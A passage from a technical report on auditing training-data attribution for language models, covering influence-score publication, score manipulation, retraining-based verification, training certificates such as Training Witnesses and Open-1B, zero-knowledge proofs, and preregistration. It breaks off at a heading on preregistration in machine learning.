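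Full scores also show how concentrated the influence is. For most of the queries that Grosse and colleagues examined, the top 500 of 5 million scores followed a power law, in which the score shrinks by the same factor each time the rank grows tenfold. Ruis and colleagues found power laws too. For their 35B model, the top documents held a larger share of the positive influence for reasoning queries than for factual ones, which seems to conflict with the idea that reasoning draws on a broader range of text. They suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it, but they say the result could be noise. For the reasoning query with the steepest curve, the top document was unrelated to the prompt. A reader with all the scores could remove such documents and check whether the difference between reasoning and factual queries remained.

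An auditor can also use the shape of the tail to estimate how much the documents outside the candidate set might matter, though not to find them. Suppose the candidate set is a thousandth of the corpus, and the share of its documents scoring above a value s falls in proportion to 1/s². If the same pattern holds in the rest of the corpus, the highest score in the whole corpus should be about √1000, or 32, times the highest in the candidate set. If the share falls in proportion to 1/s³, the factor is only 10.

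Researchers also have to decide how far down a ranking to look. Ruis and colleagues counted sources at five cut-offs between 50 and 500,000. If they had published every score with a source label, readers could have tried any other cut-off and checked whether the findings about code depended on the choice. Readers would also have needed the size of each document's gradient to repeat the re-ranking that came before the search for answers.

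As in the train example, readers would still need text or labels to know what the high-scoring documents contain. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces induction heads, the parts of a model that continue patterns from earlier in a text, and reports that the top 10% of training samples accounted for up to half of the total influence on them. Many of the highest-scoring samples were repetitive strings that looked like garbage, which no one could have learned without reading them.

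### How much space the scores take

At four bytes per score, Cohere's 200 rankings would take up

200 × 5,000,000 × 4 bytes = 4 GB

which would fit on a cheap memory stick. The gradient sizes for both models would add 40 megabytes, and one-byte source labels another 5. Cohere may have had other reasons to keep the scores private, but storage can't have been one of them.

Google's TrackStar study is harder because Chang and colleagues searched all of C4 for every query. Its 5,415 factual queries would produce about two trillion scores:

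5,415 × 365,000,000 × 4 bytes ≈ 7.9 TB

That is still less than a tenth the size of the compressed gradients. The scores for 100 randomly chosen queries would take up 146 gigabytes.

Researchers have published every score for small image classifiers. *Datamodels* (2022) estimates scores by training networks on many random subsets of the data, and Madry Lab released the complete results as *datamodels data*. The scores take up 16.9 gigabytes for CIFAR-10, a popular collection of small photographs, and 0.75 gigabytes for FMoW, a set of satellite images. The lab also provides the list of images that each network trained on and how well the network performed, so an outsider can fit the scores again instead of trusting the lab's calculations. These files are much larger, between 49 and 245 gigabytes for each CIFAR-10 setting, and whoever downloads them pays for the transfer. No developer of a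 large language model could afford to offer the same, because the method requires training so many models.

### Quantiles, histograms and random samples

A developer with trillions of scores may prefer to publish a summary. It may also worry that exact scores would help people work out which texts were in the corpus.

Quantiles take the least space to publish. Evenly spaced ones leave out the detail among the highest-scoring documents, since the top percentile of Cohere's candidate set contains 50,000 documents. It would be better to give the score at ranks 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and so on from both ends of the ranking, together with the running total of influence. This takes a few hundred bytes per query, or about two megabytes for all 5,415 TrackStar queries, and shows how concentrated the influence is and the shape of the tail.

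A histogram gives the number of documents in each band of scores. If the developer splits the counts by source, readers can also see whether code or web pages dominate each band. But neither quantiles nor histograms show whether a document that scored high on one query also scored high on another, so readers can't use them to calculate correlations between queries.

A random sample of documents keeps that information. The scores of 10,000 documents for all of Cohere's queries on both models would take up 8 megabytes. They would give each correlation to within about 0.02 if the data were well behaved, but a few documents can dominate a correlation between influence scores. There is a 98% chance that the sample would miss all ten documents in the example above and show a correlation near zero instead of 0.33. The developer should therefore add the top 1,000 documents for each query, with their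 scores for all the other queries. This would add at most 100,000 documents per model, or 80 megabytes for both models.

A developer that draws its own sample can keep drawing until it likes the result. To prevent this, it could publish a Merkle root of the complete score file and then use a public random number, such as the next national lottery draw, to choose which documents to reveal.

### Training a model to give the desired scores

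A ranking can be manipulated even when every score is computed correctly. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) kept the training data and the influence formula fixed and searched for models that were about as accurate as the honestly trained model but whose influence scores ranked a chosen training image first.

The researchers worked with three collections of photographs. An existing network, ResNet50, turned each photograph into 2,048 numbers, and they trained a linear classifier on those numbers. They picked 50 training images at random from each collection. For each image, they adjusted the classifier's parameters step by step to raise that image's influence on the test set and lower the average influence of the images ranked above it. They kept the parameters within a fixed distance of their original values so that accuracy wouldn't fall far.

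| Collection | Accuracy of the honest model | Images moved to first place, losing at most 3 points of accuracy | Best result at any loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 64% | 90%, losing 5.7 points |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 92.2% | 88% | 94%, losing 5.4 points |
| Caltech-101 | 94.9% | 74% | 85%, losing 3.8 points |

A cruder attack, in which the researchers gave the chosen image extra weight during training, never moved any image to first place. Yadav and colleagues think their own attack works because many models can make nearly the same predictions while relying on different training examples. But their attack doesn't always work, and they prove that for some datasets no linear classifier of this kind ranks a particular example near the top. Images that already had very high or very low scores were the easiest to move.

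An auditor who recalculated the scores from the altered model would find that they matched exactly. Choosing the test examples independently is a better defence. When Yadav and colleagues calculated influence on test images that the attack hadn't used, the chosen image often lost first place, though it was more likely to stay in a longer list of top images.

Yadav and colleagues also found a manipulation that needs no search. In a two-class linear classifier, multiplying every parameter by the same positive number leaves all the predicted labels unchanged but makes the model more or less confident, which changes the influence scores. They then used the manipulated scores in a procedure that relies on influence to make models fairer. On a standard measure of unfairness, the resulting models differed by up to 16% from models trained with the unmanipulated scores.

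These results suggest that scores for language models could be falsified too, but they don't demonstrate it. The largest classifier in the photograph experiments had about 206,000 parameters, and Yadav and colleagues leave large models to future research. A language model's developer would have to alter the model it sells or pass off an altered copy as that model. It might be easier to calculate the rankings with several saved copies from the same training run and publish the ranking that suits the developer best, although the study didn't test this.

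One suggested defence is to check that small changes to the model's parameters can't reduce its training error. This makes sense for a small classifier, but an auditor would learn little from it about a large language model, because training normally stops before the model reaches that point.

People who supply training data can cheat as well. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) describes two ways for contributors to craft data that earns undeserved credit. In tests with image classifiers and text generators, the attacks inflated the contributors' payments by 185% to 643%. A developer could therefore publish every score honestly and still mislead readers.

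### Checking invented scores with linear algebra

An easier way to falsify the scores would be to make them up. Yadav and colleagues point out that real influence scores have a structure that random numbers lack. Each score is the dot product of the query's gradient and a vector that depends only on the document and the model, so if one query's gradient is a linear combination of two others, its scores must be the same combination of those two queries' scores.

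Take an invented model with only two parameters and three documents:

| Query | Gradient | Scores for the three documents |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 3, 1, −2 |
| Second | (0, 1) | 1, 4, 2 |
| Third | (2, 1) | 7, 6, −2 |

The third gradient is twice the first plus the second, so the third row of scores must be twice the first row plus the second. If the developer reported 7, 6 and 5, an auditor would know something was wrong without seeing the documents.

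The rank of the score table (the number of rows that aren't combinations of other rows) can't exceed the number of parameters. The auditor needs the model's parameters to calculate the queries' gradients. The auditor also needs as many queries as there are parameters to set up the test, and Yadav and colleagues use the same number again to run it.

For Cohere's smaller model, that means about 14 billion queries, but the study had 100. The gradients of 100 different queries are almost certainly independent, so no row has to be a combination of the others, and Cohere could have passed with a table made up entirely of random numbers.

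TrackStar comes closer because Chang and colleagues compressed every gradient to 65,536 numbers, which limits the rank of the table to 65,536. Their 5,415 factual queries are too few to test that limit. But if Google calculated scores for 70,000 queries and 70,000 documents with the same settings, anyone could check the rank, apart from small rounding errors, without the model. That table would take about 20 gigabytes.

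A more modest test needs only three queries. A completion's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts, so a document's influence on the whole completion should equal its influence on the first half plus its influence on the second half given the first. An auditor could request all three scores and check that the scores for the two halves add up to the score for the whole. This works for the basic formula, before any division by the length of the completion or of the gradient, but not for TrackStar's final scores, which depend only on the direction of the gradients.

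These tests catch carelessly invented scores, but they can't catch a forger who makes up a list of numbers for each document and then applies the formula correctly, or one who divides every true score by two.

### Testing the scores by retraining

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) proposes a test that does catch someone who halves the scores. The test measures how well the scores predict the results of retraining the model on part of the data. It uses an interactive proof, an exchange of messages in which a party with a lot of computing power, here the developer, tries to convince one with much less, here the auditor.

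To predict the outcome of training on a subset of the documents, one adds these scores for the documents in the subset and subtracts them for the rest. The outcome can be any measurement of the model, such as how strongly it favours the right answer to a question.

Suppose there are only two documents, X and Y, and each has an even chance of being included. The best possible scores are 0.4 for X and 0.2 for Y, but the developer reports 0.2 and 0.1. If it pays the documents' owners in proportion to the reported scores, it saves half the money.

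| Training data | Actual outcome | Prediction from the best scores | Prediction from the halved scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| X only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Y only | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Neither | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Even the best scores have small errors, because X and Y together have an effect that neither has alone. An auditor could train on some random subsets, calculate the mean squared error of the reported scores and accept them if it is below a limit, such as 0.1. The halved scores would pass. A limit of 0.05 would catch them, but an honest developer would also fail if the joint effect of X and Y were three times as large, because even the best possible scores would then have an error of 0.09.

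Karchmer and colleagues therefore test how close the reported scores come to the best achievable error. In the example, the gap is 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05. The auditor chooses a tolerance ε and rejects the scores if the gap exceeds it.

The auditor needs to find the best achievable error without calculating the best scores, which would take the heavy computation the auditor wanted to avoid. Karchmer and colleagues use an existing algorithm that compares pairs of training runs. The auditor picks a random subset of the documents, then makes a second subset from it. Each document keeps its status (in or out) with probability ρ, and otherwise the auditor tosses a coin for it again. The auditor trains a model on each subset, multiplies the outcomes of the two runs, and averages the products over many pairs. As the subsets become less alike, effects from single documents shrink in proportion to ρ, while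 effects that need two documents together shrink in proportion to ρ².

In the example, the average product is 0.0201 when ρ is 0.1 and 0.0404 when ρ is 0.2. The only curve of this kind that fits both is

0.2ρ + 0.01ρ²

so single documents account for 0.2. When ρ is 1, the two subsets are identical and the average product is 0.21, which is the total. The difference, 0.01, is the error that no set of scores could avoid, and it matches the table.

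This algorithm needs a number of training runs on the order of 1/ε³, while measuring the error of the reported scores needs only about 1/ε². To avoid the larger bill, the auditor makes the developer do most of the training and checks a small part of it:

1. The auditor sends the developer a list of about 1/ε³ random subsets, each with a random seed that fixes the other chance elements of training. The auditor secretly marks about 1/ε² of them.
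2. The developer trains a model on every subset and returns all the models along with its attribution scores.
3. The auditor repeats the marked training runs and rejects everything if any model doesn't match.
4. If they all match, the auditor uses the developer's models to estimate the best achievable error, trains about 1/ε² more models to measure the error of the reported scores, and compares the two.

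To catch the halved scores, the auditor might choose ε = 0.02. Ignoring constant factors, the developer would then train 125,000 models and the auditor would spot-check 2,500. A developer that falsified 250 of its models would escape with a probability of at most

(1 − 250/125,000)^2,500 ≈ 0.007

If it falsified only 50, it would escape up to 37% of the time, but Karchmer and colleagues prove that so few false models can't shift the estimate by much more than the tolerance. These numbers stay the same for 5 million documents, though with only two the auditor could try all four subsets. Extra queries add little computation, because the auditor can measure many outcomes on the same models, and the number of training runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries.

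### Why the retraining test doesn't suit a private corpus

Karchmer and colleagues assume that both sides have the training set and that the auditor lacks only computing power. A Cohere auditor would also lack the training set, so it couldn't repeat even one of the marked training runs.

The computation required would also rule out using this approach for pretraining on a public corpus. Suppose an auditor had the few hundred GPUs that could train Google's 8-billion-parameter model in about a week. Training it 2,500 times on random halves of C4 would take about 24 years, and the developer would have to do 50 times as much training. *Datamodels* applies this approach at a practical scale. According to Karchmer and colleagues, it required training three million networks, all of them small image classifiers.

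Passing the test does not guarantee that a list of top documents is correct. When each document has an even chance of being included, the gap is the sum of the squared changes to the scores. In the example, that is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. With ε = 0.02, a developer could change one document's score by as much as √0.02, or about 0.14, and still be within the tolerance. A single document rarely affects a language model that much. Raising an irrelevant document's score from 0 to 0.01 might put it first in the ranking but would widen the gap by only 0.0001. The auditor would need on the order of 100 million training runs to detect that.

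An honest developer might also fail the audit. Karchmer and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions may give scores far from the best possible ones, in which case the auditor has to allow a larger tolerance or reject honest work. *Datamodels* likewise found that influence estimates were much worse at predicting the results of retraining than scores fitted for that purpose. The spot checks have a similar weakness. Even identical training runs can end differently, so the auditor may have to accept models that merely behave alike, which could let some cheating go undetected.

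The protocol is more promising for fine-tuning, where a dataset may have only a few thousand examples and each run is short. A company could share such a dataset with one auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could also test groups of documents instead of single ones, for example by treating all the code as one item and all the encyclopedia articles as another. The effects would be larger, so a check with a tolerance of 0.02 would be more informative.

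### Proving a calculation on hidden data

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for showing that a calculation on hidden inputs was correct without revealing anything else about the inputs. Karchmer and colleagues considered proofs of computation but decided against them, both because they require so much extra work and because a proof can certify a correct calculation from badly chosen inputs, so the scores may still be poor.

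Since then, *ZK-Value* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has shown that such proofs are practical for a much simpler kind of score. It is designed for data markets. In one example, several hospitals sell patient records to a drug company for $1 million, and the market's operator moves 5% of the money from a small rural hospital to a large client. Nobody else can detect this, because privacy rules stop them from seeing the records. With ZK-Value, the hospitals and the buyer publish commitments to their data, and the operator publishes a proof that the scores follow from the committed data and the agreed formula.

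The formula uses Shapley values as a proxy for influence. An item's Shapley value is the improvement it brings, averaged over all the orders in which the items could be added. Calculating these values for a real model would mean retraining it on every possible subset. Wang and colleagues instead sort similar items into buckets and imagine a classifier in which the items in a bucket vote on the label of a new case. If a bucket holds one item with the right label and one with the wrong label, the first gets 0.75 and the second −0.25, which add up to the bucket's share of correct votes, 0.5. These values depend only on a few counts, so the operator can prove them with little computation.

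On 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the scores took about 3 seconds to calculate and the proof took about 24 minutes. Anyone could check the proof in under 4 seconds, though the file was more than a gigabyte. An earlier system, ZK-DV, handled at most 256 images and needed about 50 minutes per seller. Wang and colleagues also tried a general-purpose proof system on their smallest dataset, where the scores take a fraction of a second to calculate. It used more than 87 gigabytes of memory and hadn't finished a proof after an hour.

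That last result is far from the scale of a language model, where someone would have to prove that millions of gradients through billions of parameters were computed correctly. ZK-Value avoids this problem because its scores don't involve a trained model. They measure how useful the data would be to a simple classifier, and they would be the same whatever the buyer did with the data afterwards.

A proof of correct calculation also doesn't show that a ranking is stable. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) presents a method for calculating a range guaranteed to contain a training example's influence if the training data shift by no more than a stated amount. With the most obvious measure of that shift, the method couldn't guarantee the order of any pair of examples.

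For now, a developer with a private corpus could let one trusted auditor recalculate part of a published score file under supervision. The gradients of 1,000 documents take only 0.02% of the work that Cohere did for 5 million. If the auditor picked the documents at random and 1% of them had false scores, the chance of missing every false one would be

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004

But a developer that wanted to hide the pages containing an answer might have to lower only ten of the 5 million scores, and an auditor checking 1,000 random documents would have about a 0.2% chance of finding one of them. The auditor should therefore also search the candidate set for the answer and recalculate the score of every page that contains it.

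## Records that tie the evidence to the training run: Proof-of-Training-Data, Training Witnesses and Open-1B

A developer could publish the Merkle root of a clean corpus, train its model on that corpus plus a million other pages, and still pass every test of the root. To rule this out, an auditor needs records from the training run itself. For attribution, those records must let the auditor detect even a small secret addition, because ten copies of a page containing the answer could make a completion much more likely.

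### A random seed that depends on the data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines Proof-of-Training-Data as any procedure that lets a developer convince an auditor which data produced a given model. In the researchers' own version, the developer gives the auditor a transcript of the run, which contains the training data, the code and settings, and copies of the model saved at regular intervals (checkpoints). The auditor could use the transcript to repeat the whole run, but this would take as much computation as the developer used, so the researchers looked for tests that need less.

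A dishonest developer has a finished model and needs a believable false history for it. It could claim that training began from parameters very close to the finished ones, or craft training examples whose gradients push the model towards the right end point. Choi and colleagues guard against both tricks by deriving the run's random seed from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the documents, and r is a number the developer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. A public program turns the seed into the model's starting parameters and the order of the documents. Changing one character in one document changes both completely. The developer has to settle the documents before it knows the starting parameters, so it can't tailor the documents to them.

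An auditor can recalculate the seed from the hashes alone, so this part of the method would work with a private corpus, but the other tests require the text.

### Testing what a checkpoint has just learned

Language models fit the text they have just trained on slightly too well, and the effect gradually fades. Choi and colleagues measure this effect by subtracting the model's error on a document from its average error on text held back from training. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the difference for each stretch of data was largest at the first checkpoint saved after the model trained on it.

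If a developer claims a stretch of data led to a particular checkpoint, the auditor can test 1% of the documents and look for this peak. The researchers estimate their new tests take 1.3% as much computation as the original run, not counting any stretches the auditor retrains.

| Cheat | How an auditor can detect it |
|---|---|
| Joining the start of one run to the end of another | The parameters jump at the join, and later checkpoints show no trace of the earlier data |
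| Hiding the jump by inserting blends of the two checkpoints | The inserted checkpoints lack the usual peaks |
| Listing data that the model skipped | Too many of the listed documents lack a peak |
| Training on extra data without listing it | The parameters may move unusually far, and retraining that stretch gives a different result |

Unlisted data is the hardest to catch, because the auditor can't test for text nobody has mentioned. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues added unlisted data to a single stretch of training, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more as computer code. The search for peaks missed both additions, but the parameters moved suspiciously far, and retraining confirmed the cheating.

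Even the smaller addition came to about 25 million tokens, or 48,000 documents of 512 tokens. The researchers acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches of training, so it would surely miss ten copies of an answer page. They also acknowledge that it can't yet detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors.

The auditor also has to see the data, code and parameters. To keep them confidential, Choi and colleagues suggest running the tests on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust.

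### How Training Witnesses records a run

*Training Witnesses*, published by Houjun Liu and Pratyusha Sharma in September 2026, describes a system that records every training step and replays a random few while training continues. A recording program runs alongside the training program and builds a certificate as follows:

1. Before training starts, it signs an opening record with hashes of the starting parameters and the training program.
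2. Before each step, it records short codes for the current parameters, the optimizer's internal state and the batch of text.
3. After the step, it records codes for the new parameters and the new optimizer state.
4. It calculates a random-looking number from the records so far. In about 1% of cases, this number tells it to rerun the step with the declared text and compare the results.
5. It adds a hash of the previous record, signs the new one and replaces the signing key.

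Each record contains a hash of the one before, so nobody can edit an old record without breaking the chain. Nobody can re-sign an edited record either, because the key that signed the original no longer exists. The codes at the end of one step must also match those at the start of the next, which makes it hard to insert an unrecorded step between them. The number in the fourth step depends on the outcome of the training step, so the developer can't know in advance which steps it could safely falsify.

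Recording billions of parameters in full at every step would be too slow. The program instead makes a sketch by multiplying each table of parameters by a fixed, much narrower table of random numbers and hashing the small result. Suppose this shrinks a row of 1,000 parameters to 10 numbers. With exact arithmetic, any change to 10 or fewer parameters in the row must alter those numbers, so a cheat would have to change at least 11 in a coordinated way to keep them the same. When the program replays a step, it also compares one parameter at random, which is more likely to expose the cheat the more parameters they have changed.

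Liu and Sharma tried to defeat the sketch by retraining a model with 100 million parameters to change some of its outputs while keeping the sketch the same. They couldn't change the outputs much without worsening the model's predictions on ordinary training text.

### Asking whether the model trained on a passage

For each batch, the program records one secure hash of the whole batch and a separate code for every sequence of a fixed number of consecutive tokens. To check whether the developer used a passage, an auditor calculates the passage's codes in the same way and looks for them in the certificate. If the passage is at least as long as one of these sequences and none of its codes appear, the declared batches contained no exact copy.

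A Bloom filter can support the same conclusion about a list of documents. The certificate adds evidence that the list is complete, because the random replays test whether the declared text produced the new parameters.

A developer could still hide text inside the training program, or start from a model that had already learned it. The system therefore measures the program's size, and the auditor needs a copy of the starting model.

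For a model with 2.02 billion parameters split across two GPUs, recording every step and replaying 1% of them took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and 1.11 times as much memory. With those settings, *Training Witnesses* reports near-certain detection of secret additions large enough to poison a model. Smaller ones have a much better chance of escaping. If a developer adds ten copies of an answer page, each in a different step, the chance that the program replays none of those steps is

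0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

With 500 altered steps, the chance of missing all of them would be less than 1%. Replaying 10% of the steps would reduce the chance of missing all ten copies to 35%, but would take more computation.

### Trust and privacy in the certificate

The recording program runs on the developer's own computers, and its code is scrambled to protect the secret keys inside. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't extract, imitate or alter this program. They asked an AI agent to forge a certificate, and it failed after eight hours, but a large company would have far more time and skill than the agent, and they haven't done a full professional security audit. Their mathematical argument would also hold if a cryptographic proof replaced the scrambled program, but they chose scrambling because it is faster.

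The certificate contains only a hash of the training program, so the training method stays private. The auditor does receive the starting and finished models, which suits a developer that releases its parameters anyway.

The training text is less well protected than it looks. The formula for the codes treats each run of tokens as the digits of a long number. Suppose the text is 4, 7, 2, 9, each run has three tokens, and the base is 10. The two codes are then 472 and 729, and

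729 − 10 × 472 = −3,991 = 9 − 4 × 1,000

Anyone who has both codes can work out that 4 left the run and 9 entered it. The real formula uses another base and keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime, but the same subtraction works. There are about 100,000 possible tokens, so a computer could try each one as the token that left. If the prime is large enough, almost always only one choice would give a valid token entering the run.

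Someone could repeat this along the batch and recover most or all of the text. A developer with a private corpus should therefore show these codes only to a trusted auditor or calculate them with a secret key. Using a secret key has the same drawback for outsiders as salting.

### Why a replay normally gives a different answer

Replaying a step on another computer normally gives slightly different parameters, even with the same program and data. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits,

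(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different GPUs split it differently, so their results can differ slightly. An auditor using different hardware has to accept these small mismatches, which could hide a small cheat.

*Open-1B*, by Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn (2026), describes a language model with 1.61 billion parameters whose training steps anyone can replay bit for bit. Gensyn wrote its own library of mathematical operations, RepOps, to make this possible. RepOps adds numbers in the same order on every device. It also rounds after each multiplication and again after each addition, because some hardware combines the two and rounds only once. It treats extremely small numbers as zero, as Apple's GPUs do, and calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position. Gensyn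 also fixed the order of the training text so that it doesn't depend on how many GPUs share the work.

### Auditing Open-1B one step at a time

Gensyn trained Open-1B on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 GPUs for about a month. It released the full training dataset, the training code, an audit program, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and hashes for individual steps. The audit program repeats the work of the 48 GPUs one at a time on a single device. It combines their gradients in the original order, updates the parameters and compares the result with the published hash.

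Judging by Gensyn's speed measurements, one of its GPUs would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and more than two years to replay the whole run. The researchers therefore want many volunteers to check different steps. Even one undeclared document would change the hash, so replaying steps could expose the ten copies of an answer page that random checks would probably miss. But if nobody replays the steps that contain those copies, outsiders must still rely on Gensyn's account. Auditors also depend on RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary.

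Exact replay makes training much slower. On all 48 GPUs, Gensyn's version ran about five times slower than the standard software, PyTorch. That figure excludes hashing, which added about six seconds per step, or a fifth of the total time. It also compares Gensyn's 8-bit arithmetic with PyTorch's 16-bit arithmetic, and when both used 16-bit, Gensyn's version was nearly nine times slower. The 8-bit version also learned less well, and by the end of training it gave the correct next token about 18% less probability than the PyTorch version.

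Open-1B is fully open, so anyone can read the training text, score it or search it for missing documents. A company with a private corpus couldn't let the public replay its training, but it could publish a hash for every training step and later let a court-appointed expert replay some of the steps.

Exact replay would also make removal experiments easier to interpret. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results when they repeated training on identical data. With Open-1B, repeated runs would match, so any difference after removing a document must come from the removal. The auditor would still have to compare that difference with the effect of removing a random document, since even a trivial change can alter the rest of training.

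The release also includes the starting parameters, data order and text that an auditor would need to calculate MAGIC scores for this run. Someone would first have to check that training with 8-bit numbers is smooth enough for that method.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A company with a private corpus would ideally publish a zero-knowledge proof that a committed dataset produced a committed model. Auditors wouldn't need to see the dataset or the model, or trust a program on the company's computers. *zkDL* (2023) presented the first such proof for deep learning. According to *Training Witnesses*, zkDL takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. Other proofs of training are much slower. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the overhead of two systems for image classifiers, Kaizen and ZKAudit.

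In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) handled much larger models by limiting their proof to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small tables added to the model and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Their proof covers every calculation in a fine-tuning step and hides the data and parameters. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report that proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it.

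| System | What one proof covers | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million | 328 seconds |
| zkLoRA | One LoRA fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's error on chosen text | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's error on chosen text | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

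The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable. Proofs are slow partly because they use whole numbers in a special arithmetic instead of the short floating-point numbers that GPUs handle well, and partly because they have to account for every intermediate value. The proof for one LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. It fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the program handles one layer at a time.

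At 249 seconds per step, a company could prove 1,000 steps of fine-tuning in about three days. Pretraining is far out of reach at that ratio, since proving a one-week run on the same hardware would take about 19 years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that Shavit, one of the researchers behind Proof-of-Training-Data, had already judged zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for this purpose and proposed a jointly trusted cluster instead. *Training Witnesses* mentions a 2026 proposal by Pierre Peigné and colleagues to certify frontier-scale training with dedicated hardware, but describes it as a formal sketch.

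Liang and colleagues prove only how well the finished model predicts certain text, which takes less computation than proving the training run. The developer first commits to the model, then the auditor picks the text, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit it. The researchers estimated the proving time by adding up times for separate operations rather than timing a complete proof. Their method doesn't show which data produced the model, but an auditor could use it to test whether the model predicts a large set of supposedly influential pages better than similar pages written after training.

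*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training hide the data and the model but reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

### From a verified run to a verified score

Training records mainly help with presence and coverage. They can show that a document was in the training data and that the developer searched the same corpus the model trained on, but not that the developer scored every document in it.

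These records could also help verify how candidate documents were selected, if the developer plans ahead. In the Cohere study, Ruis and colleagues took six documents at random from each batch. A developer that published a Merkle root for every batch could use a public random number drawn after training to choose the six. An auditor could then confirm that the developer hadn't picked a convenient candidate set.

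A certificate identifies the exact parameters and documents that the developer should have used to compute influence scores. None of these records verifies the scores themselves, so a developer with a flawless certificate could still invent them. Of these methods, only Open-1B also helps with interpretation, because it makes the training text public.

For auditors to verify the scores, the developer would also have to prove that it computed them correctly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how ZKAudit could allow this. The developer commits to its dataset and model and proves that training on the dataset produced the model. Auditors can then request any calculation on the hidden data and parameters, including influence scores, and receive the result with a proof that it is correct.

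Computing each document's gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the model, much like a small training step. If proving one gradient took two minutes, about as long as the fastest zkLoRA step, proofs for the roughly 80 documents in Cohere's demo would take less than three hours on one GPU. Proofs for all 5 million documents would take 19 years. The real times would probably be longer, because LoRA updates only a small part of the model and the developer would also have to prove its approximation of the Hessian.

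Another option is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can certify which program it ran. It could cover the entire candidate set much faster, but auditors would have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

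## Fixing the queries in advance: lessons from Registered Reports

Even if a developer proved that every score in its paper was correct, readers wouldn't know how many queries it had tried and left out. Suppose an attribution method is useless, but 5% of its lists of top documents look persuasive by chance. A developer that privately tries 200 queries should then expect

200 × 0.05 = 10

persuasive lists, which is plenty for a paper. The chance of getting at least three is 99.8%. If the developer had named three queries in advance, the chance that all three lists would look persuasive would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

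A company that can run one trial can probably run 200. Ruis and colleagues could hold the gradients of about 80 queries in memory at once, so 200 queries would have required three passes over their 5 million documents.

The 5% is a made-up figure, and the real rate depends on how vague the claim is. Many lists of extracts from novels might seem to be about survival, but few would happen to give the height of Mount Everest. A developer could estimate the rate by mixing lists of random documents with the real ones and asking judges which look persuasive.

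Full score distributions for the ten printed queries wouldn't reveal the other 190. A developer could also keep a single query and vary the analysis. Three ways of normalising the scores, four cut-offs and two ways of judging documents give 24 combinations. If each had an independent 5% chance of looking persuasive, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71

The real figure would be lower, because related analyses tend to agree. Preregistration deals with both problems by requiring the developer to publish its queries and planned analysis before anyone knows the results.

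### What happened in psychology

In a Registered Report, the strictest form of preregistration, reviewers assess a study's plan before the researchers collect any data. If the journal approves the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow it. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and according to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), more than 300 journals have adopted it.

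In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

Some of that gap probably has nothing to do with the format, because researchers chose how to publish and may have used Registered Reports for hypotheses they already doubted. The Registered Reports also included more replications. In *Positive result rates in psychology*, a 2019 talk on preliminary figures, Scheel reported that 42 of 68 Registered Reports repeated earlier studies, while none of the ordinary papers did. But replications can't explain most of the gap, because the hypothesis was supported in only 54% of the Registered Reports that tested something new.

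A dated plan may achieve much less without a journal's promise to publish. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) examined whether ordinary preregistration also lowers the share of positive results. It excluded Registered Reports and matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that had no preregistration. The shares were almost the same, at 69% and 68%. Two earlier comparisons, which mixed Registered Reports with ordinary preregistered studies, had found lower shares for the preregistered group (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%).

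These percentages aren't directly comparable with Scheel's, because van den Akker and colleagues counted many results per paper instead of one. They also looked only at published papers, so they couldn't count preregistered studies that failed and were never published. That is a good reason to require attribution studies to report their unsuccessful results as well as their plan.

### Preregistration in machine learning

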